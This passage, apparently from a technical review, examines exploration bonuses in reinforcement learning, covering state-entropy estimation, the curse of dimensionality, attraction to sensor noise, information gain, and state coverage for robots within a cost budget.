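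Suttle and colleagues estimate this quantity from the same nearest-neighbour densities, but they know of no correction like ln k − ψ(k) for it. They prove that the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Their limit on the bias shrinks as well, but only if k also grows, because one term is proportional to

√( ln(N/ε) / k )

where ε is the probability that the bound fails. In practice, they note, k is at most 15. With 500,000 samples and ε = 0.05, this term is then about 1 before multiplying by an unknown constant, so the bound says little about the accuracy of the estimates that agents actually use.

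In their tests, agents collected 500,000 steps with each kind of bonus, and other algorithms then learned walking and running tasks from the recorded data alone. The best result with behavioural entropy beat the best with ordinary entropy and with random network distillation on all five tasks. When the task was to make a four-legged robot walk, behavioural entropy scored 845, compared with 756 for ordinary entropy and 699 for random network distillation. It also beat Rényi entropy, another generalisation with an adjustable parameter, on four of the five tasks. But the researchers tried eight settings for behavioural entropy and only one for ordinary entropy, though they also tried the latter with a larger dataset. Picking the best of eight gives an advantage even if the settings differ only by chance.

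*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) adds state entropy, weighted by α, to the task reward. It proves that, apart from constants, this sum equals the agent's return when an opponent changes the reward function in the worst way within certain limits. The opponent takes the most reward from the states the agent visits most, so an agent that relies on a single route can lose more reward.

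Ashlag and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a goal, then put a wall in the way. Agents trained with both state and policy entropy got round the wall more often than agents trained with policy entropy alone. In a grid world with small scattered obstacles, policy entropy alone did slightly better. They also prove that either kind of entropy can make an agent's worst outcomes worse by any amount, because neither rewards predictable results. State entropy may therefore help a robot get round a blocked path, but it does not teach the robot to avoid risk.

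The benefit also depends on using enough episodes for each entropy estimate. Suppose two corridors, each ten cells long, lead to the goal. A single episode through either one has an entropy of at most ln 10, so a policy that alternates between them scores no better than one that always takes the same corridor. When the estimate pools many episodes, the alternating policy scores ln 20. In the puck task, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage with only four episodes per estimate. Performance without the wall hardly changed, so a designer would not notice the problem unless they tested for it.

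*K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) maximises the entropy of all the states that a group of policies visits together. If two policies each cover a different half of the 100-cell floor, each has an entropy of only ln 50, or 3.91, but together they reach the maximum of 4.61. The nearest neighbour of a state may come from another policy's episode, so each policy gains by visiting states that the others do not. To save memory, the policies share the first layers of one neural network, and each has its own small output network.

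De Paola and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated copies of Ant at once, controlled by one, 10 or 50 policies. On open ground, the single policy reached the highest entropy, probably because it learned from all 1,000 episodes in each round, whereas each of the 50 policies learned from only about 20. On terrain with pyramids or caves, the 50 policies reached a higher entropy with fewer samples. The 50 policies also differed more from one another than the 10 did on all four terrains.

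When the robots later had to reach a goal, De Paola and colleagues tried all 50 policies and trained the most successful one further with PPO. Early learning was faster than when starting from the single exploration policy, but the final success rates were similar. Both did much better than starting from random weights. The method suits simulators, because on a real machine someone would have to run 50 exploratory policies to choose one.

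## Why do these estimates get worse as the state has more dimensions?

Whether it comes from counts, a novelty network or nearest neighbours, the estimate for a state depends on the agent's visits to similar states. As the state gains dimensions, the space grows so fast that the agent hardly ever visits two similar states. This is the curse of dimensionality, a term Richard Bellman coined in his work on dynamic programming.

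The state of a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg has 36 dimensions, made up of 12 joint angles, 12 joint speeds and 12 numbers for the position, orientation and motion of its body. Ten bins per axis give 100 cells for the square floor and 10³⁶ for this robot's state space. If the robot entered a million new cells every second, it would need about 3 × 10²² years to visit them all. Even with two bins per axis, there are about 69 billion cells.

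Estimates based on the distance to recorded states also get worse, because samples lie further apart in higher dimensions. If N samples fill a d-dimensional unit cube evenly, the spacing between neighbours is of the order of N^(−1/d). For a million samples, this is about 0.001 in two dimensions and 0.7 in 36, so the closest recorded state may be very different from the current one.

Yang and colleagues, who developed the neighbour counts for choosing goals, found that their agents visited a negligible fraction of the cells in the binned state space. Each visited cell held about one sample, so entropy over the cells depended only on how many cells the agent had entered. A count-based bonus would also barely distinguish between states, because almost every state would have a count of one. They therefore measured coverage with the nearest-neighbour estimator. In their illustration, two sets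 of points occupy the same nine cells and have the same binned entropy, ln 9, but their nearest-neighbour entropies differ by more than 3.

Most of a high-dimensional space also lies near its boundary. On the square floor, 19% of the area is within 0.05 of a wall. In a 36-dimensional cube, 98% of states have at least one coordinate that close to its limit. A robot that visited these states evenly would nearly always have some joint angle, speed or other quantity near an extreme, where a machine is most likely to break.

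### Why novel and familiar states look alike

The squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per dimension. With d dimensions, the average of this sum grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only with √d. As a result, the typical distance keeps growing while its spread stays roughly constant, an effect called distance concentration. Two random points in a unit square are about 0.5 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a 36-dimensional unit cube they are about 2.4 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so most distances are within 10% of the average.

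As the number of dimensions grows, the nearest point becomes almost as far away as a typical one, which is a problem for any method that searches for neighbours (*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, 2026). With a million random points in the unit square, the nearest is about 1,000 times closer than a typical point. In 36 dimensions, the nearest is about 1.3 away, more than half the typical distance. Collecting more data helps little, because the contrast between near and typical points increases very slowly with the number of samples (*On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, 2012).

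Suppose the four-legged robot walks to a spot half a unit away from anywhere it has been, while its other 34 coordinates vary at random between 0 and 1. Its typical distance from an old state is then 2.43, compared with 2.38 if it had stayed where it was. This 2% difference is much smaller than the random variation in the distances, which is about 10%, so a bonus based on them would mostly reward chance differences in posture and speed.

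But distances can still identify the right neighbours even when they are concentrated. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) separate each measurement into a true value and random noise, and ask how often the noise changes which of two points is closer. If the gap between the two true squared distances grows faster than √d, where d is the number of dimensions, the noise eventually stops mattering, but if it grows more slowly, the two points become equally likely to appear closer.

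Suppose the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent compares a familiar state with an old record of that state and a record of a different state. If the different state differs by 0.5 in only one coordinate, their formula gives an 84% chance of picking the right record with 36 coordinates and 59% with 1,000. If it differs by 0.1 in every coordinate, the chance rises from 91% with 36 coordinates to almost 100% with 1,000. The formula is exact only in the limit of many dimensions. Extra dimensions therefore make the comparison more reliable when they carry information about the difference between the states, and less reliable when they add only noise.

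### How many samples a density estimate needs

Statisticians describe the difficulty of an estimation problem by its minimax rate. This is how fast the worst-case error of the best possible estimator shrinks as the number of samples n grows. For a density in d dimensions, Bertin, Genest and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax properties of Dirichlet kernel density estimators*, give the rate

n^(−β/(2β + d))

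where β measures how smooth the density is. With β = 2, for example, the slope of the density may change only gradually from place to place.

The rate above comes from balancing two errors. A kernel estimate of bandwidth h averages the density over a region of that width, which introduces an error of about h^β. The region contains about n · h^d samples, so the error due to chance is about 1/√(n · h^d). Narrowing the region reduces the first error but increases the second, because the region then contains fewer samples. The two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(2β + d)), and substituting this h into h^β gives the rate.

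With β = 2 and constants ignored, an error of 0.1 requires 10^((4 + d)/2) samples, which is 1,000 in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in 36. Halving the error takes eight times as many samples in two dimensions and about a million times as many in 36. A million samples would give an error of 0.01 in two dimensions and 0.5 in 36.

Estimating a smoother density takes fewer samples, but *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing* (2024) explains that a kernel can exploit smoothness above β = 2 only if it takes negative values somewhere. The Gaussian kernels in kernel counts are positive everywhere, so they cannot use this extra smoothness. A walking robot's density may also be far from smooth, because its joint speeds jump when a foot hits the ground.

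To find the direction in which states become less familiar, an agent must estimate the slope of the density, which is even harder than estimating the density itself. The classical convergence rate for derivatives, quoted in *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing*, implies that reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10⁶ samples in two dimensions and 10⁴⁰ in 36.

*Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) asks how fast the number of dimensions may grow with the data if the error is still to vanish. The answer is more slowly than

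β · ln n / W(β · ln n)

where W is the Lambert function, the solution w of w · e^w = x. With β = 2, this expression is about 11 for a million samples and 19 for a million million. These figures are not thresholds for a particular data set, but they show how little extra data helps.

### Whether entropy is easier to estimate

Entropy is a single number, so one might hope to estimate it without knowing the whole density. De Paola and colleagues, for example, use nearest neighbours to avoid an explicit density estimate, which they call problematic in high dimensions. Han, Jiao and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal rates of entropy estimation over Lipschitz balls*, worked out how much easier the problem becomes. For smoothness β up to 2, the best possible error is about

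(n · ln n)^(−β/(β + d)) + n^(−1/2)

If the density stays above a positive minimum everywhere, the first term becomes n^(−4β/(4β + d)), which is much smaller. The minimum matters because the slope of −ρ · ln ρ becomes infinite as ρ approaches zero, so small errors in the estimated density of rare states have a large effect on the entropy.

The table gives the order of magnitude for β = 2 and an error of 0.1. It ignores constants, which may also grow with the number of dimensions.

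| State dimensions | Cells, ten bins per axis | Spacing of a million samples | Samples for density | Samples for entropy | Samples for entropy, density above a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10² | 0.001 | 10³ | 10² | 10² |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁵ | 10³ | 10² |
| 12 | 10¹² | 0.3 | 10⁸ | 7 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10² |
| 36 | 10³⁶ | 0.7 | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁵ |

Entropy is therefore easier to estimate than the density, but in 36 dimensions an accurate estimate is still impractical unless the density has a positive minimum. An agent that has not visited most of the space has a density near zero there, so it can rely on the favourable rate only after it has explored. An exploration bonus also depends on which states are unfamiliar, and even an accurate entropy estimate would not identify them.

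Suttle and colleagues proved a bound on the bias of behavioural entropy estimates, which also gets worse as the number of dimensions, d, grows. One term in the bound is (k/N) · ln N in one or two dimensions and (k/N)^(2/d) · ln N in more. With N = 500,000 samples and k = 15, this term is 0.0004 in two dimensions and 7.4 in 36, before multiplying by an unknown constant. By comparison, covering the whole square floor instead of a quarter of it raises the entropy by only 1.39. In practice, Suttle and colleagues reduce the state to fewer features before searching for neighbours.

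### Why robot data are harder still

The minimax rates assume independent samples from one fixed distribution. A robot's successive states are not independent, because each is close to the one before. If a quantity has a correlation of 0.99 from one step to the next, and the correlation fades exponentially, its average over a million steps is about as accurate as the average of 5,000 independent samples.

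Correlation also distorts nearest-neighbour distances. In a sparse data set, the nearest neighbour of a state is often the state one step earlier, so the distance between them depends on how fast the robot was moving. A bonus based on this distance can reward speed instead of novelty. Comparing each state only with states from other episodes avoids this problem.

The distribution also changes whenever the policy does. Suppose an agent spends the first half of training in one room and the second half in another. The pooled data have an entropy of ln 2, the maximum for two rooms, although neither policy explored more than one. Using only recent data avoids the mixture but leaves far fewer samples.

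*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) shows how badly pooled training data can distort transfer entropy, a related statistic that measures how much the history of one series helps to predict another. The paper tests pairs of agents from separate training runs, which could not have influenced each other. Each agent had gradually reduced its random exploration, and this shared trend was enough to produce false signs of influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another.

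Discarding the early part of training cut these rates to 3.05% and 11.8%. A test that shuffled the data only within short blocks of training time gave 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the intended 5%. The agents played simple games and the statistic was not state entropy, so the figures do not apply to robots. But any agent that reduces its exploration over time produces the same kind of drift.

Another difficulty is that the choice of units can determine whether the robot explores new positions or new joint speeds. Suppose one state differs from the current one by half a metre in position, and another by one radian per second in the speed of a joint. The squared distances are 0.25 and 1, so the change in joint speed counts as more novel. If the designer records position in millimetres instead, the first squared distance becomes 250,000, and the change in position counts as more novel.

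### When only a few dimensions matter

The number of coordinates matters less if the visited states lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The manifold's number of dimensions is called the intrinsic dimension of the data. If three quantities determine all 36 coordinates, the intrinsic dimension is three, and halving the radius of a small ball leaves about an eighth of the samples inside it, compared with one in 69 billion if all 36 coordinates varied freely. Estimating the density with an error of 0.1 then takes about 3,000 samples instead of 10²⁰.

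*Uniform Convergence of the Kernel Density Estimator Adaptive to Intrinsic Volume Dimension* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2018) proved that a kernel estimate can benefit from this, because its error depends on how quickly the probability inside a ball shrinks with the radius, not directly on the number of coordinates. But the formula must divide by the bandwidth raised to the intrinsic dimension, so the designer has to know that dimension. The same is true of a nearest-neighbour entropy estimate. If every distance doubles, the estimate rises by 3 · ln 2, or 2.1, with the correct dimension of three, but by 25 if the designer enters 36.

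Theory gives some reason to expect a low intrinsic dimension in control. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the states an agent reaches from one starting state within a short time concentrate near a manifold of at most 2m + 1 dimensions. Here m is the number of action dimensions, each of which contributes one direction in which it pushes the state directly and one for its second-order effect. The machine's own drift contributes the last direction.

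The bound does not depend on the number of state dimensions, but it can still be high. The four-legged robot has 12 motors, so its bound is 25. At that dimension, reaching a density error of 0.1 would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ samples. The measured dimension may be lower. In tests on four simulated robots, Tiwari and colleagues found that it stayed below the bound and far below the number of state dimensions.

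The proof assumes deterministic motion, very wide networks with one hidden layer, tiny learning steps and access to the true value function. The robot data came from policies trained for a task, which may keep a robot to a narrow set of movements. A second test used a linear system with up to ten dimensions. Suitable commands over time could drive this system to any state, but the states that the neural policies reached had an intrinsic dimension of at most three. The low dimension therefore came partly from the policies, and an agent trained to visit a wide range of states may not keep it.

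### What the remedies leave out

The most direct remedy is to estimate novelty over a few hand-picked coordinates. Mutti and colleagues used 15 fingertip coordinates for a simulated hand and only the two position coordinates for the Ant robot in a maze. The designer has to know beforehand which coordinates matter, and the agent gets no reward for exploring the others.

The loss arises because the entropy of the full state is the entropy of the kept coordinates plus the average entropy of the others once the kept ones are known. Suppose a state consists of one of 100 positions and one of ten speeds. Visiting all 1,000 combinations equally often gives an entropy of ln 1,000, or 6.91. If the bonus depends only on position, a robot can reach the maximum of ln 100, or 4.61, while always driving at the same speed, so it may never learn how its brakes behave at other speeds.

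Standardising the state, as random network distillation does with its inputs, gives metres and radians per second comparable weight. But it does not reduce the number of dimensions, and it magnifies the noise of a sensor whose readings barely change. It also weights changes only by their size relative to each coordinate's spread, even though the same small relative change may be harmless in one coordinate and break a motor in another.

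Researchers have to compare agents on the same scale. If one robot covers one metre and another covers ten, dividing each robot's positions by their own standard deviation hides the ln 10 difference in entropy. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) avoids this by computing one mean and one standard deviation from equal numbers of states from every method. On that common scale, its new method showed no consistent gain in state entropy over soft actor-critic. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares entropies only within one environment, with the same dimensions, normalisation and number of neighbours.

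*State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (RE3) uses an untrained network with fixed random weights to compress each camera image into a short vector. The exploration bonus grows with the distance from that vector to the third-nearest stored vector. Because the weights never change, the distance between two images stays the same, and the program can store the vectors instead of recomputing them.

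The RE3 paper compared this random encoder with two that kept learning during training and one pretrained on photographs. Agents with the random encoder learned simulated control tasks from fewer samples. In a hopping-robot task without rewards, where the agent saw only images, the random encoder also led to higher entropy in the robot's true joint positions and speeds than the learned encoders. That comparison used three runs. Training with an encoder that predicted actions took roughly twice as much computation as training with the random one.

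These results depend on the structure of convolutional networks, which makes the networks respond to shapes in images even before training. A list of joint angles and speeds has no such structure. A random linear map of such a list roughly preserves its distances if the output is long enough, so it also preserves the effects of noise and badly chosen units of measurement on those distances. The RE3 paper does not claim that learned representations are unnecessary, and suggests that pretrained ones might work better for more complex images.

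*Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (Park and Lee, 2026) tested the RE3 bonus on simulated robots with rare or delayed rewards. In a sparse-reward walking task, agents with RE3 or the other standard bonuses failed to learn effectively. Park and Lee's method used RE3's novelty score but rewarded the agent for reaching the edge of the explored region, and its average return was 706. Replacing the score with the error from random network distillation made the results only slightly worse, so how the agent used the novelty score seems to have mattered more than which score it used. However, the method needs a learned dynamics model. The sparse tasks also rewarded only reaching distant positions, so they did not test whether the robot had tried varied postures or speeds.

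Learned representations can drop irrelevant detail more selectively. An encoder that learns to predict the robot's actions, as in E3B, tends to keep what the robot controls and ignore details such as a flickering background. But distances between states change as the encoder learns, so a familiar state can start to look novel again. Contrastive encoders, which learn to match altered versions of the same image, depend on alterations that suit the observations. In the RE3 tests, a contrastive encoder worked badly on compact grid observations, for which the usual image shifts and colour changes made no sense.

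Ashlag and colleagues' formula accepts the raw state, a learned encoding or selected features. This choice affects safety as well as efficiency. Training an encoder to predict the robot's actions does little to make it represent a person walking past, because the robot does not control that person. The encoder may then give the same encoding to two states that differ only in whether someone is standing in the way, and the bonus does not encourage the robot to learn the difference.

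## When does a novelty reward lead the agent away from useful information?

Even an exact visit count records where the agent has been but not what it learned there. The agent may learn nothing from a new state if it could already predict the reward or if the state differs from familiar ones only by noise. An agent that tries to cover many states may also miss the one observation it needs to answer an important question.

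### Novelty and uncertainty about reward

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple problem in which a density-based bonus is a poor guide even if the density estimate is perfect. The agent repeatedly chooses an action x, a vector of d numbers, and receives the reward

r = θᵀx + noise

It has to learn the weights θ to find the best action. Suppose there are two weights, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent initially treats each weight as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. After the agent has tried actions x₁ to x_n, its uncertainty about the average reward of an action x has the standard deviation

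√( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x ), with Σ = I/100 + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ

The table compares this uncertainty with the bonus from a kernel count that has a bandwidth of 0.1 and includes the current visit.

| Actions tried so far | New action | Pseudo-count | Bonus | Uncertainty about reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), 100 times each | (0.7, 0.7) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| (1, 0), 200 times | (1, 0.1) | 122 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

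In the first row, the agent knows both weights to within about 0.1, so it can predict the new action's reward although it has never tried anything similar. In the second row, the new action looks familiar, but the agent knows nothing about the second weight because it has never tried an action whose reward depends on it. The bonus is 11 times as large in the first row, although the uncertainty there is a tenth of that in the second.

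The waste grows with the number of dimensions. Osband and colleagues note that covering the space to within a distance ε takes on the order of 1/ε^d measurements, while an efficient agent needs only about d. With ε = 0.1 and 12 dimensions, that is a trillion measurements compared with about 12, ignoring constants.

The uncertainty has the same formula as the elliptical bonus, with the action as the feature vector. A novelty bonus can therefore track uncertainty about reward if the reward is linear in the bonus's features, but a designer rarely knows such features in advance. If the reward could be any function, the agent could learn nothing about one place from measurements in another, and it would have to cover the space.

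Osband and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty about value, without a model of the dynamics. They train an ensemble of value networks and add a different fixed random function to each. The networks' estimates converge where there is plenty of data, while the random functions keep the estimates different elsewhere. In each episode, the agent picks one network and takes the actions with the highest estimated value under that network.

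In one test, the agent earned a reward only if it moved right at every one of N steps, and each move to the right had a small cost. Random exploration needs about 2^N episodes to solve this task, but the ensemble's learning time grew roughly as N³. An agent with a count-based bonus did much worse at every bonus weight tested, even with the true visit counts. In a second test, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, with a cost for moving. The ensemble with random functions was the only method that earned a positive reward. But its algorithm compares a finite list of actions, so continuous commands would require an additional policy network.

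### Comparing policies by the evidence they collect

Uncertainty about reward matters only if the agent has a task. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compare policies without assuming a task. They start from a set of possible worlds, each a complete rule for how the environment responds to actions. The agent's only evidence about which world it is in is its history of actions and observations.

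Policy A is at least as good as policy B if a program given only A's history can imitate the histories that B would have produced. The program may use random numbers, and A may run for longer than B. Without being told which world is the true one, the program must produce imitations with nearly the right probabilities in every possible world. The error is the largest difference between the real and imitated probabilities of any event, and it must shrink to zero as A runs longer. Anyone who has A's evidence can then make any decision almost as well as with B's. A strictly dominates B if, in addition, B's history cannot be used to imitate A's in the same way.

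Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display off. Play keeps the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ever ring. The display shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses and a colour that depends on a fair coin flip, and the agent already knows these rules. In both modes, every second observation shows whether the alarm is ringing.

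Inspection strictly dominates play. Given an inspecting agent's history, a program can copy the alarm readings and generate the display readings with coin flips. It cannot reconstruct the inspection answer from a playing agent's history, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or may never ring. The program can only guess, with an error of 1/2. If a policy inspects with probability p, the error is (1 − p)/2.

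A count-based bonus nevertheless favours play. There are four possible observations, and each earns 1/√(N + 1), where N is how often it has already occurred. If the same observation occurs H times, the bonuses add up to

1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√H ≈ 2√H

After inspection, the display always reads 0, and so does the alarm unless it rings. At most two observations in the whole run differ from 0, so the total bonus is at most 2√H + 2. If the agent plays and always presses the second button, about half its observations are 0 and the rest are split between two other readings. The total is then about

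2√(H/2) + 2 · 2√(H/4) ≈ 3.4√H

Over 10,000 steps, play earns about 340 and inspection about 200. Viteri and colleagues prove that play can earn at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4 over H steps. At H = 64 this bound is 18.3, compared with at most 18 for inspection, and the gap widens as H grows. Every policy that maximises the bonus over 64 or more steps therefore skips inspection. The preference for play may begin earlier, since the proof covers only runs of 64 or more steps. It disappears if the agent maximises the total bonus over an infinite run, which is infinite for every policy, or the long-run average, which is always zero.

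Rewarding state entropy can lead the agent away from useful information, as an example with three states shows. From the first state, the agent can take a test that moves it to one of the other two, depending on an unknown bit, or make a random move that takes it to either with equal probability. It then stays in that state forever. For a given value of the bit, the test always leads to the same state, whereas the random move spreads the visits over both states across runs. With a discount factor of 0.99, the entropy of the discounted state distribution is therefore 0.06 for the test and 0.74 for the random move. An agent that maximises entropy chooses the random move and learns nothing about the bit.

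### When intrinsic rewards succeed

In the alarm example, the agent does inspect if its reward is information gain, which measures how much each observation changes its beliefs about which world it is in. This holds for every finite run and every discount factor below 1. But over an infinite undiscounted run, all policies earn the same total reward, because an agent that watches forever eventually hears any alarm that rings.

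How the reward measures a change in belief also matters. In another example, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, the first action earns 1.875 in its single update, while the second earns 1 for each bit it reveals, or 3 in total.

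Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always favours a strictly better policy if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a positive probability. A small average error then guarantees a small error in every world. For example, with 1,000 equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.1 in each. With infinitely many worlds, as in the alarm example, this guarantee can fail, though they prove it for some infinite sets under stronger conditions.

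They also computed optimal policies for 22 small problems with four or eight possible worlds. Each policy had five steps of experience from which to reproduce the histories of six three-step reference policies with an error of at most 0.02. Information gain succeeded on eight problems, the count-based bonus on five and random actions on four. Two scores that directly measured how well a history could imitate others succeeded on 14 and 16. These scores are not yet a practical substitute because they require a full list of possible worlds, and an earlier version did no better than a standard belief-based reward in any of ten tests.

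### Attraction to noise

Random variation can come from natural scenes as well as displays. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which an agent may watch forever because it can never predict them. They point out that count-based bonuses have the same problem.

Suppose a robot's camera can distinguish 100 shapes of a cable fluttering in front of a fan. After 10,000 visits to a spot where nothing moves, the bonus there is 0.01. After 10,000 visits beside the cable, the robot has seen each shape about 100 times, so the bonus is 0.1. Three cables moving independently can form a million combinations, so almost every observation is new.

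Sensor noise distorts state entropy in the same way. If a robot stands still in a place where its sensors are ten times noisier, the entropy of each affected reading rises by ln 10, or 2.30. That is more than the point robot gains by covering the whole square floor instead of a quarter of it.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports that bonuses for errors in predicting the next state have the same weakness, even with a perfect model. Random network distillation has a fixed target, but noisy observations still give its predictor new inputs to learn. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with this bonus spent two to four times as long in a room with a noise source as an agent that learned to reach goals. Its measured coverage was 0.91, compared with 0.36 for the goal-reaching agent, because the grid used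 to measure coverage counted different noise values as different states. The higher coverage did not make it better at the task, and its success rate fell by about 11% when the noise was present, compared with about 8% for the goal-reaching agent.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested several bonuses on a continuous-control task with an underpowered car. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of 100 cells that the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

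| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress, the paper's own method, rewards the agent when its model's predictions improve. Pure noise gives no lasting improvement, so the reward fades. With noise, this method lost the least coverage, but without noise it did worse than two of the others. Part of each method's drop in coverage may be due to lost time, because the car could not move while the noise was on.

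The last row uses the approach of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which, like E3B, learns its features by predicting the agent's actions. These features protect less against noise that the agent's own action switches on, because the noise then helps identify the action.

A designer who knows how noisy the sensors are can correct for the noise. *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) proves that the entropy of the true states is at least the entropy of the observations minus the average entropy of the noise. If the observations are spread evenly over 100 values, but each state produces any of ten values with equal probability, the guaranteed state entropy falls from ln 100 to ln 10. The robot might then have visited as few as ten states equally often.

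In grid-world tests, Zamboni and colleagues found that maximising observation entropy worked almost as well as maximising true state entropy when the noise was low, but much worse when it was high. When readings were reliable in some areas and almost random in others, penalising unreliable readings recovered much of the loss. *How to Explore with Belief* (2024) instead proposes maximising the entropy of the states that the agent infers from its observations.

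### How far the objections reach

Viteri and colleagues study policies that maximise a reward exactly, and they acknowledge that an agent may gather evidence during training that its final policy would not collect. An agent that trains over many episodes would probably try inspection at least once before settling on play. That does not help a machine that gets only one run or cannot undo its early choices. Osband and colleagues measured learning itself, and the count-based bonus did badly in their tests too.

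A stronger argument for coverage is that it requires neither a task nor a list of possible worlds. Data from across the state space can be used for tasks that nobody has chosen yet, as in Suttle and colleagues' tests with recorded data. An agent that explores only to resolve uncertainty about one reward may have to start again when the reward changes.

Information gain is also harder to compute. Hou and colleagues explain that it usually requires a probability distribution over models of the environment, which takes a lot of computation to maintain when observations are high-dimensional. Joseph and colleagues describe an earlier method that measures information gain along whole trajectories but works only in low-dimensional state spaces. Even learning progress requires a model that predicts the next observation, so none of these methods is model-free.

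Some kinds of information gain also fail to solve the noise problem. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent rewarded for learning about the current state receives a reward of ln 6 for every throw of a fair die. The reward fades only if it measures learning about something fixed, such as the probabilities of the six faces.

### Choosing a bonus

If the task is known and there is enough compute for several value networks, uncertainty about value is a better guide than novelty, and it does not require a model of the dynamics. If the task is unknown, coverage is a reasonable objective, as long as the designer excludes readings that vary but carry no useful information. If the agent can learn an accurate model, rewarding information gain about the dynamics is less likely to attract it to noise.

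For a kernel count, the bandwidth should be much larger than the sensor noise. Suppose all 36 coordinates of the four-legged robot have independent noise of the same size. If the bandwidth is ten times the noise, a second visit to exactly the same state adds about 0.7 to its count on average. If the bandwidth equals the noise, the visit adds only about three billionths, so states the robot has already visited are still counted as new.

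The choice of bonus also affects how often the robot enters the hazard. Once the point robot knows the hazard's edges, it learns nothing more about the cost by driving inside, but a count-based bonus still rewards it for entering each unvisited cell there. A bonus for uncertainty about cost would stop rewarding those visits. Until the robot knows the edges, however, that bonus would be highest where the robot cannot tell whether a state is safe.

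## How can an agent cover the state space within a cost budget?

An agent that maximises state entropy spreads its time over the whole state space, hazards included, and a cost budget limits how much of that time it may spend in danger. Together they give the problem

maximise H(ρ) subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where H(ρ) is the state entropy and d is the cost budget for an episode of T steps. There is no task reward. Yang and Spaan call this task-agnostic safe exploration. The agent explores before anyone has chosen a task, and the resulting policy can later guide training on a real one.

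### The best distribution on the square floor

The point robot's hazard covers 20% of the floor and costs 1 per step, so a budget of d limits the robot's share of time in the hazard to d/T. Suppose for now that the robot could have any density ρ it liked, regardless of how it moves. We can attach a weight ω to the average cost per step and maximise

H(ρ) − ω · E[c(s)]

Setting the derivative to zero at every state, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives

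ρ(s) ∝ exp( −ω · c(s) )

This has the form of the Gibbs distribution in physics, with cost in place of energy. The density is uniform inside the hazard and uniform outside it, but lower inside by a factor of e^ω.

A budget of 50 steps per 1,000 allows 5% of the time in the hazard. The density there is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, and the density elsewhere is 0.95/0.8, or 1.19. The ratio between them is 4.75, so ω = ln 4.75, or 1.56. The entropy is

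−0.05 · ln 0.25 − 0.95 · ln 1.1875 = −0.09

The table repeats the calculation for other budgets.

| Budget per 1,000 steps | Density in the hazard | Density elsewhere | Weight ω | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.81 | −0.04 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.56 | −0.09 |
| 25 | 0.125 | 1.22 | 2.28 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.24 | 3.21 | −0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | infinite | −0.22 |

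For every budget up to 200, the best policy uses the whole budget, because each extra visit to the hazard raises the entropy. A designer who sets d = 50 should therefore expect about 50 unsafe steps per episode. The weight ω is also the rate at which entropy grows as the budget increases. At a budget of 5%, one more percentage point of time in the hazard adds about 0.015 to the entropy. This rate becomes infinite as the budget approaches zero, so no finite weight keeps the robot out of the hazard completely.

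A small budget can raise the entropy much more than the table suggests, because the robot may have to cross a hazard to reach more of the safe floor. Suppose a hazard strip 0.1 wide ran from wall to wall and cut the floor in half. With no budget, the robot could cover only the 45% of the floor on its own side, for an entropy of at most ln 0.45, or −0.80. Crossing the strip takes about two steps, so a budget of two steps per 1,000 would let the robot spend half of each episode on each side, which raises the entropy to about ln 0.9, or −0.11.

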